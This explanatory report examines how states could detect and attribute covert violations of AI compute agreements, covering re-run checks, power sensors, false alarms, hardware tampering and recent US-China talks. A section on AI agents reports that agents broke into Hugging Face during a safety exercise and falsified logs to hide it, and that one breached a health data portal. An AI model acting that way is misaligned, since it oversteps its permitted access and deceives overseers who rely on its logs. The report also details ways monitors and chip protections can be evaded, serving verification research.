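# Plausible deniability and attribution in covert violations of AI compute agreements

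## What is a compute agreement, and what does it mean to attribute a violation?

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits AI chips or what anyone may do with them. "Compute" means processing power, both for training an AI model (building it by adjusting it repeatedly on large amounts of data) and for running it for users afterwards. For the most capable systems, specialised chips in data centres perform nearly all of this computation. States that accepted such a limit would want to check on one another. Detection means establishing that a violation took place, and attribution means establishing who is responsible for it, up to and including a government. Attribution can fail even when detection succeeds, so states could be sure that somebody broke the limit without knowing who.

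### Why chips, and what kinds of rule

AI development needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who holds data or algorithms can send a copy across a border in minutes, but chips are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue for controlling compute because it is easier to put checkable controls on a physical asset. They add that chips tailored to AI significantly outperform other hardware, so a cheat who falls back on ordinary processors loses a lot of speed.

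A single chip fits in a hand, but a cluster large enough to train a leading model fills a hall and uses as much electricity as a small town. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that inspectors could visit such a hall and count the chips. It recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because many data centres train no AI and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor.

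The simplest rule would cap the number of chips that a state, or the companies in it, may own. Owning more would violate the rule even if the extra chips sat unused in crates. MIRI proposes counting and tracking chips, but not capping their number.

A limit on training runs, by contrast, restricts an activity. It is usually set as the total number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would together perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly three times a limit of 10²⁵. Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total, and so would ten small clusters sharing the work, if they can share it efficiently. Harack and colleagues assume that they can, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point. MIRI adds that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so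 an operator's assurance that its chips only serve users needs checking.

Finally, states could agree on rules of use, which govern what developers do with models rather than how large the models are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test each future frontier model for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, developers could not deploy the model on a large scale until further tests showed that they had dealt with the risk.

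The choice of rule affects what evidence remains after a violation. Somebody had to buy, ship and install any surplus chips, and each step may have left paperwork. A finished training run leaves logs and meter readings, plus a model that its owner can copy or delete.

### Where the United States and China stand

No binding compute agreement between the United States and China is publicly known. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by or in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage mentions chips or training runs.

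The incident channel does touch on attribution, though. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it is an open question whether the text defines an "incident". In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worries that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In that case, an innocent government would struggle to prove its innocence. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side.

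Trump and Xi's November meeting produced little in writing. They met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

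udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round of the dialogue in September and that the next would take place on 27 November. In the month after the Shenzhen summit, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as uncertain. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The November round may have gone ahead without a published result, or it may have been delayed.

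Published expectations for the talks did not include compute limits. The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents and a wider multilateral framework. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. This is an export control, which one state imposes on others, and China has not agreed to any of it.

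There is no record of violations under a compute agreement to learn from, so the evidence has to come from technical proposals for verification, export-control cases, older arms-control regimes, international law and formal models.

### Checking what a state declares, and what it leaves out

Verification is how states find out whether others are keeping an agreement. The inspected state, which technical papers call the Prover, tries to show that it complies. The verifier, which is another state or an international body, examines whatever evidence it can get. Baker and colleagues divide the work into two tasks.

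One part of verification is checking that the inspected state used its compute as declared. The state reports which models it trained, on what data and with what code, preferably through technical means that protect its secrets. The verifier then checks whether the models and their outputs were produced that way and have the properties the rule requires. A common proposal is to rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust and compare the results.

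The other task is to check that there are no undeclared uses. For data centres it knows about, the verifier can use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then compare that with what the state declared. Any gap needs explaining. The verifier also has to be confident that nobody is hiding a data centre somewhere else, or a large scattered collection of chips. This is harder, because it requires evidence that something does not exist. Harack and colleagues see only limited use here for satellites and spying, since one state has no reliable way of learning in detail what another state's computers are doing.

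An alarm, in what follows, is any monitoring result that does not match what the inspected state declared.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence for these tasks: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network traffic between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance more or less on its own. For now, many of the technologies do not exist or have had no serious testing, and a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after perhaps five years of serious effort.

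Both papers are about how to tell whether a state is complying. Who is responsible for a violation is a separate question, and the six sources differ a good deal in how much they help answer it. A power meter or network tap may reveal that a particular cluster did undeclared work, but its readings don't identify the person who ordered it. Staff and intelligence sources can reveal orders, payments and motives, but these are the sources whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, and a government that wanted to cheat through a company would presumably choose a small and loyal one.

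### From an alarm to a government

Suppose several states, including B and C, have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁵ operations. A data centre in State C holds 10,000 AI chips, and a local firm runs the building and the machines. A company headquartered in State B rents all the chips and has declared that it uses them to answer customers' requests with a finished model. Over 90 days, the verifier's power and network sensors record a pattern that looks like training, on a scale of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which raises an alarm.

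Getting from there to a charge against a government takes answers to five questions.

1. Was there a violation?
2. Who had access to the machines?
3. Who owned or used them?
4. Did a government direct or tolerate it?
5. Can this be shown to others?

Detection settles only whether there was a violation, not who committed it. An apparent violation may be a false alarm, caused by a drifting sensor or by an ordinary company workload that looks like training. If the violation was real, the suspects include the local firm's engineers, who had access to the machines, the tenant's staff, who had remote access, and possibly an intruder. But having access doesn't prove that any of them was responsible. The firm could have sold idle hours to somebody else, and the tenant could be a front for a customer not named in any contract, as in chip-smuggling cases.

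Suppose all of that is settled, and the company from State B did train the model. Its government may have ordered the run, known about it and done nothing, or learned of it only from the verifier. State C's role is also in question, because the machines were on its territory and one of its firms kept them running. International law has separate tests for a state that directs a company and for a state that fails to stop one, so "direct or tolerate" covers two different accusations.

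Attribution also depends on who has to be convinced. A verifier may be certain of a violation because of an intercepted call that it cannot publish without losing the source. Baker and colleagues list this as a drawback of national intelligence, since third parties find it harder to verify. Other members of the agreement, if asked to join in penalties, would have to take the verifier's word or refuse.

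### Deniability and the weight of evidence

A government has plausible deniability when it can disclaim an act because nobody can conclusively show its role, even though the act itself may be visible to everyone. In the invented case, State B could accept every sensor reading and still say that a private company broke the rules abroad without telling anyone. State C could say that it rented out a building. Each denial is plausible if outsiders cannot rule it out with the evidence they have.

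An innocent government would deny involvement just as a guilty one would, and a company acting alone can leave the same traces in the data centre as one acting on secret orders. A denial is therefore weak evidence either way, and the verifier needs a method for deciding how much a given piece of evidence should change its view.

The standard tool is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence changes a belief, takes a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds:

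odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Take the claim that a violation occurred. The numbers are invented:

- Before the alarm, the verifier puts the odds of a violation at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.
- An alarm has a 90% chance of sounding if there is a violation and 5% if there is none, a ratio of 18, so the odds become 18 to 9: a probability of about 67%.

Even when a violation is certain, it may be unclear whether State B's government ordered the training run. The sensors would have recorded the same pattern whether the order came from a ministry or from the company's own management. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the sensor data don't change the verifier's belief about the government's role, however good the sensors are. In these terms, plausible deniability means that the evidence others can obtain has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether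 the government was involved.

The rule also explains some honest disagreements, in which a state reasons as correctly as the verifier but remains unpersuaded. A state friendly to the accused might have started at odds of 1 to 99 that there was any violation. The same alarm raises those odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

The formula's inputs have to come from elsewhere. The 5% in the example is the rate at which compliant data centres set off alarms. If the true rate were 30%, the ratio would fall from 18 to 3 and the verifier's estimate from 67% to 25%. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the monitoring equipment, so a verifier would have little basis for choosing between the two rates.

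## Was it a violation, a fault or an accident?

In the hypothetical case, sensors in State C picked up what looked like a training run at three times the limit. Cheating would explain that, but so might a faulty sensor, a forgotten software update or a customer with unusual requests. The verifier has to rule out these other explanations before it can reasonably accuse any government.

### How checks produce alarms

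The most direct check is to re-run a random sample of the work in the operator's log. For a finished model, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a sample of users' prompts and comparing the outputs. For training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model partway through. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, applies the declared code and data, and checks whether this produces the next checkpoint.

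This fails if the operator can rewrite the log once it knows what the verifier will ask for. Hashes prevent that. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show, on request, that its declared work matches those hashes.

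Re-running logged work can't reveal unlogged work. The verifier needs power accounting, which compares a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, to detect that.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats missing data, or data that don't match their hash, as an outright failure by the operator. A re-run that gives a different result is more ambiguous. The operator may have lied about the work or the settings it used, or something may have malfunctioned. The draft's examples of innocent causes are a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case.

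### Why honest work can fail a re-run

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do enormous numbers of these sums in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (how many requests the chip handles together).

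These tiny differences can change a model's text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among scored candidates, and a rounding difference can change the choice when two candidates are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found such flips to be rare. But each token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts diverge after the first flip, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. Anyone who compares only the finished texts will see a large discrepancy, even though it began with a rounding difference.

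*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports ten sessions in which a fixed model ran once on a fixed input and then twice more on the same input. Of the 20 repeats, 16 matched the original output token for token and four did not, so a verifier that required identical text would have raised a false alarm in one check out of five.

One response is to tolerate small differences. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that comparing hashes rejects every legitimate re-run of a step whose output varies. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on how to measure the distance between two results and how much distance to accept. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compare each token with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced from the same random seed. Given one output from the declared model and one from a cheaper, compressed version,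 their method identified which was which more than 99.9% of the time within 300 tokens. This figure is not a false-alarm rate, which also depends on where the verifier sets the threshold.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) does report how often its checks raised false alarms. It set the tolerance at twice the largest error seen in honest runs, and then caught every planted error without rejecting any honest run. However, it repeated each check only ten times, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in a hundred.

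Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inference, the running of a finished model, may need no tolerance. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards, as long as the chip type, model, software and division of work between chips stayed the same. Batch size is the only relevant setting that changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test it matched all of about 71 million intermediate values, so a verifier might not need the same chips.

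The exceptions were certain compressed models. Their software used atomic operations, which let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Something similar could explain the four mismatches in *Seal, Then Sample*, though that is a guess.

Ordinary software updates can also cause mismatches. When Cankaya compared versions of Nvidia's software from before and after a major update, the model's intermediate values differed by 1% to 5%. A later, minor update did not change them. An honest operator who installed an update that changes these values and forgot to log it could repeatedly fail exact re-runs until somebody noticed.

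Hardware errors are much rarer. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found memory errors on the order of up to one or thirty per billion hours of a device's operation. A data centre with 10,000 chips runs for about 88 million chip-hours a year, so even at the higher rate it would have fewer than three errors a year, and most of those would not affect the sampled work. The studies predate today's AI chips, so the exact figures may be off. Still, if a state blamed cosmic rays for several failed checks a month, its explanation would be very unlikely to be true. Repeating the calculation usually shows whether such an error caused a failed check, because these errors don't recur.

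### Can a verifier re-run training as reliably?

Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers, and some common software for this uses atomic operations. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses alternatives to these operations, and Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. So at least some leading developers can make training reproducible, but it is more doubtful that a treaty could require this of everyone.

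A commenter on Cankaya's working draft objected that exact re-runs need every part of the system to behave identically, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the custom code and the whole data pipeline. A single varying component is enough to spoil the result, and any update may introduce one. Cankaya replied that identical results are already the norm for inference. The commenter accepted this but still objected for training, because each step builds on the previous one and there is "no cheap sampled re-check to fall back on".

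A verifier can re-run the stretch between two checkpoints without repeating the whole history, so that last claim seems too strong. But the stretches have to be short, because *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that recalculated models drifted further from the recorded ones as the stretches got longer. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the drift but slows training. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because in some training experiments the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

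Cankaya would verify inference first and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That order is awkward for an agreement that caps training runs, but it might be good enough for the invented case. The tenant in State C declared only inference, so the verifier could test that claim without being able to reproduce anyone's training.

### Imprecise sensors

Power accounting, by contrast, covers undeclared work but measures it crudely. Chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, according to Baker and colleagues, and electricity use doesn't convert precisely into operations. To stop a cheat from hiding work by claiming inefficiency, the verifier would assume that declared work ran efficiently. But an honest, less skilful operator could then look like a cheat. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% of theoretical speed and the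 operator manages 40%. The declared work would account for only 80% of the chip-hours, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips, 2,000 would appear to be doing secret work.

Even the weather slightly affects throughput, which varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier either use realistic estimates of efficiency or help the operator reach the assumed level.

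In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate an upper bound on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record. This bound can show that any violation must have been small, but it can't show that one occurred, because an honest operator's record is also consistent with some hidden computation.

Other detectors use the pattern of the current rather than the total. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and built a detector using only recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers). The detector raised an alarm at anything unlike those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours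 of declared work.

That figure comes from a test in which the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. The half-hour of inference produced no alarms, but so short a test is compatible with a true rate of six false alarms an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce more than a thousand every hour. A real system would presumably combine readings from many chips, which Kimpson did not test.

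Most false alarms came from permitted work that a detector had never seen. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A detector from an earlier study, trained to recognise attempts at evasion, classified every sample of prompt-reading as training. In a rough test, a detector that relied on recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The absence of an alarm also proves little, because a detector could miss training if training had got into its reference recordings.

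An alarm from Kimpson's detector means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily that anyone trained a model. The detector also reacted to computing unrelated to AI, and to a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

### How many checks are enough?

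For checks on logged work, random sampling is surprisingly efficient. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the probability of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya's draft gives these values:

| Checks | If 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.0% |

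The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a modest one, as long as each has far more records than the sample. The checks also take little hardware. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors, or at least ten times as many if they have to imitate the chips' rounding. That many checks would catch a 0.1% rate of false records 96% of the time. The formula holds only if the operator can't predict the sample and every check of a false record exposes it. A generous tolerance undermines the second condition because it can let false records pass.

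The verifier can use the same formula to work out how long to test its own equipment. To be 95% confident that honest work fails fewer than one check in 100,000, it needs to run about 300,000 checks on work known to be honest, with no false alarms. That would take a month at 10,000 checks a day, and is far more testing than any of the experiments above included.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that the verifier passes this test, and that exactly one honest check in 100,000 goes wrong. At 10,000 checks a day, it still gets about 36 false alarms a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the inspected state has a secret programme, and that such a programme would cause four true alarms a year. Averaged over both possibilities, that makes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 true alarms a year. The probability that any given alarm is real is then:

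0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 36.5) ≈ 0.5%

A government that responded to an alarm with "your equipment is faulty" would be right about 199 times out of 200. Counting alarms wouldn't do much to help detect a secret programme either, because the programme would raise the yearly total from 36 to about 40, and chance commonly moves that total by about six in either direction.

A second check makes a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real. Suppose it confirms every true alarm and only one false alarm in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Then only 0.0365 false alarms a year would be confirmed, or roughly one every 27 years, and the probability that a confirmed alarm is real would rise to 0.2 ÷ 0.2365, or about 85%.

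The 85% figure assumes that the two checks go wrong independently. If an unlogged software update spoiled the original re-run, repeating it with the same wrong settings will spoil it again. If 1% of false alarms had a cause that also produced a false alarm in the second check, the 85% would fall to 33%. If all of them did, it would return to 0.5%. Repeating a calculation is a good test for a flipped bit, but a poor one for a mistake in the evaluation software. The verifier needs another kind of evidence to detect such a mistake, such as a power record to compare with the re-run.

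The 5% starting estimate and the four alarms are made up, and a state that started from 50% would reach a different answer. But with false alarms this common, even that state would put the chance that a single unconfirmed alarm came from a violation at about 5%.

### Hiding among tolerated errors

A commenter on Cankaya's draft objects that a cheating state would exploit the false alarms. Instead of trying to evade the sampling, the state could keep its violations small enough to resemble ordinary errors, and a verifier used to frequent false alarms would come to dismiss them. The draft recognises that deterrence suffers if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if every bug counted as a violation.

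This matters more when more computing fits inside the tolerance. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 1% tolerance could hide the work of 100 chips, which would need about eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed in the invented case. But a state with a million declared chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for the entire 90-day run, if it could split the work between sites. A tolerance that looks harmless in each building may therefore be far too large for a country. The verifier would have to add up small gaps across sites and ask why they are all in the same direction, although honest inefficiency could also produce that pattern.

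Exact re-runs are the best answer where they work. Cankaya claims that logging the right settings "removes any plausible deniability in output numerics", because an honest result must then match the re-run to the last bit. That would remove the ambiguity for logged inference, but power accounting, and probably training, would remain as imprecise as before.

### When an AI agent acts without orders

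A real violation can also be an accident. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions by itself, such as running code or logging in to other computers. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They did so during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

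A government or company accused of breaking a compute agreement could now say that an AI agent started the work without being told to. A few years ago, this would have sounded desperate. It's now a reasonable possibility, which also makes it a better excuse for the guilty. In a VOA interview about the planned US-China incident channel, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. But the same intrusion could belong to either category, depending on instructions that outsiders haven't seen.

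The evidence to look for is those instructions, the agent's permissions, and what its operator did on finding out. Falsified logs make all this harder to establish, which is a good reason to store hashes of the logs where neither the operator nor its agents can alter them. The excuse also becomes less plausible the longer the job runs. An agent might start an unauthorised job overnight, but a run that occupies 10,000 chips for 90 days displaces other work and shows up in electricity bills, so by the third month somebody has noticed it and let it continue.

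### The Vela flash

In one famous arms control case, it was never settled what had happened or who was responsible. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere flash twice because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and Vela satellites had detected many earlier tests this way.

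This time, though, the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they had not before, and aircraft sent to collect radioactive debris found none. A White House panel under the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. It thought a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite and thrown up fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Many analysts in American intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories disagreed, and later researchers have argued that it was a test, citing underwater sound recordings and radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. Those who believe there was a test mostly suspect Israel, possibly with South African help, though neither government has acknowledged one.

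## Who tampered with the hardware?

Engineers can open a data-centre sensor after an alarm, whereas nobody could bring the Vela satellite back to examine its sensors. If they find that somebody has altered the sensor, an innocent fault becomes unlikely. But many people handle a monitoring device before and after its installation, so the verifier then has a new list of suspects.

The tampering may have caused the alarm, or it may have been a failed attempt to prevent it. In the hypothetical case, the tenant in State C may have trained a model while an accomplice tried, without fully succeeding, to make the sensors under-report. Or the tenant may have been answering customers' requests, as it declared, while someone made the sensors report training that never happened.

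### From the designer to the inspector

One company designs an AI chip, and a foundry (a factory that prints circuits on silicon) makes it. An assembler mounts the chip on a board and loads its firmware, the low-level software that starts it up. Carriers take the board to a data centre, where the operator's staff run it and inspectors visit. The device that monitors the chip goes through the same stages, often handled by other companies.

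| Stage | Who has access | Interference that could explain a later alarm | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, and whoever can approve software updates | A hidden function, or false performance figures that make honest work look excessive | Design files, approval records, the same flaw in every unit |
| Foundry | Production staff | Circuits that are not in the design | A mismatch between chip and design, sign-off records |
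| Assembly | Factory staff and parts suppliers | Substituted parts or altered firmware | Part numbers, firmware that differs from the approved version |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs officers | A substituted or altered device | A broken seal, a gap in the delivery record |
| Operation | Staff, contractors, intruders, and tenants working remotely | A disconnected, moved or altered sensor | Entry logs, camera footage, missing readings |
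| Inspection | Inspectors and their escorts | Damage or alteration during a visit | Visit records, each side's own footage |

A verifier can distinguish tampering at the design stage from tampering at the foundry by comparing a chip with its design. Baker and colleagues describe removing the chip's layers one by one and scanning each under a microscope. If the chip contains circuits that the design lacks, suspicion falls on the foundry. If it matches, any harmful function was already in the design, though someone still has to recognise it as harmful. The process destroys the chip, so the verifier can inspect only a random sample.

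Interference at the foundry would also leave witnesses. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval. But a foreign verifier may not be able to question those people or see the records.

The number of altered devices is another clue. The same alteration in every unit suggests that the designer made it, while alterations found in only one room suggest somebody at the site. But a supplier could have altered only the units meant for one customer.

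Companies may also be working with their governments. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude. Under that assumption, if the United States were inspecting American-designed chips in a Chinese data centre, the supplier and the verifier would effectively be one suspect. If the chips were Chinese, the supplier would instead be grouped with the inspected state.

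### Seals, enclosures and chip fingerprints

A tamper-evident device shows that somebody has interfered with it, while a tamper-proof device is supposed to prevent interference or at least become useless to anyone who attempts it.

The simplest tamper-evident device is a seal. Nobody can open a sealed box without breaking the seal. The seal also carries a hard-to-copy mark, such as a random pattern of scratches. An inspector photographs the pattern when fitting the seal and checks the seal against the photograph at the next visit, which should expose a replacement.

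Chips have natural irregularities that can serve the same purpose. No factory can make every transistor exactly alike, so signals take slightly different times to pass through the same circuit on two chips of the same design. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that converts such differences into numbers. The verifier sends a new chip a set of inputs, records the responses, and later repeats some of the inputs. Temperature and age change a few bits of the response, so the verifier accepts a near match. A different chip would typically get about half the bits wrong.

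A match shows that this is the chip the verifier originally recorded, but not that its software is unchanged or that nobody has attached anything to its wiring. If somebody swapped the chip before the verifier recorded it, the verifier recorded the substitute, and every later check of that substitute will produce a match.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full paper behind MIRI's digest, discusses a tamper-proof enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. This would stop a thief or a cheating operator from using the chip. It would also give a saboteur an easy way to destroy expensive chips, and investigators would have less to examine.

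Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee protection against a highly capable adversary. The draft therefore treats seals and PUFs as one layer of defence and relies mainly on physical monitoring.

A broken seal shows that something happened to it between two inspections. Even if the verifier can rule out an accident, the seal doesn't show who broke it. If inspectors come every 30 days and 40 people entered the room in that time, all 40 are suspects, and so is anybody who got in without signing the log. An electronic seal that records when it was opened might narrow the list to the six people on one shift, but it could not show which of them opened the box, or whether a manager, a ministry or a foreign intelligence service had asked them to.

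### The suspects and their motives

The inspected state is the obvious suspect, because it has access to the building and would benefit from a sensor that under-reports. But as Cankaya's draft points out, the verifier would notice if its monitors stopped sending records. A cheating state would therefore have to make those monitors, and any belonging to a third party, produce plausible false records. Somebody who only wants to cause a crisis has an easier job, because they can just break something. Crude damage is therefore weaker evidence against a capable government than it first appears, though a government might settle for it if it needed the monitors out of action only briefly.

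A rogue employee might tamper with the hardware to sell computing time privately or because of a grudge against the company. Employees know the building and its routines, but they are less likely to have the manufacturer's secret keys. An alteration that required those keys would therefore point to somebody with more resources, or to an employee with outside help.

A supplier could be spying for its own government, or could have hidden a defect to avoid an expensive recall. If it hid a defect, neither the inspected state nor the verifier would know why the device was malfunctioning, and each might honestly suspect the other.

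The verifier is also a suspect. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and Cankaya assumes in a draft that a malicious verifier would try to steal models, code and training data. Such a verifier might welcome a false alarm as a pretext for demanding more access.

Finally, a third state may want the agreement to fail, perhaps because it benefits from the members' rivalry or fears that they will impose the same limits on it. It would want the tampering to set off an obvious alarm, and it might plant evidence against the inspected state, so investigators have to be cautious even when the evidence points clearly to one government.

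The direction of the altered sensor's error is some evidence of who tampered with it, because under-reporting benefits the inspected state and over-reporting benefits anyone who wants to raise an alarm. But an inspected state that feared discovery could disguise its own tampering as a clumsy attempt to frame it. Any state could also practise on copies of the monitoring system, as Cankaya's draft notes, and so avoid many of the mistakes that investigators hope to find.

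### How secure are the chips?

A successful attack on a chip's protections would be evidence of who did it only if few organisations could defeat them, and today's protections are too weak for that. Baker and colleagues call the protections' track record mixed at best. In one of their examples, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot, which should ensure that a device starts only with approved software. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data during processing and to establish that a machine is trustworthy.

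Device security has improved somewhat. People commonly broke into iPhones by publicly known methods in the early 2010s, but such methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. However, security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel's own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities the company discovered in 2024, and Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws.

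In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers could use such keys to fake evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data-centre operator has.

Stolen keys are a particular problem for attribution. A chip can use a private key to sign messages about its location or its work, so that others can check that the messages came from it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false messages that look genuine, so a valid signature proves only that the sender had the key. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

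Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They consider separate monitoring devices more promising, because their makers can put security ahead of speed and use suppliers that the verifier trusts. But dedicated security devices also have a poor record, so using them would only reduce the problem.

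### Narrowing the list of suspects

Cankaya's draft proposes building each network tap from several simple devices that have separate supply chains and hash the same traffic. With only two devices, if their hashes differ, the verifier knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the verifier can usually identify the odd one out, and therefore which supply chain to investigate first.

Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 1% chance of delivering a compromised device. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two devices are compromised is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. But the chances are not independent if all three suppliers use the same foundry, or if one intruder can reach all three devices. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using several suppliers to detect backdoors (hidden means of access or control) that are activated without coordination.

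Joint vetting helps establish whether someone altered a device before or after installation. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design. The inspected state would oversee manufacture, scan the devices and take a random sample apart, and the verifier would make similar checks. If both sides had approved a device on arrival, neither could easily blame its manufacturer later. The verifier could also keep some units from each batch in storage. If the stored and installed units had the same alteration, it was probably made before delivery.

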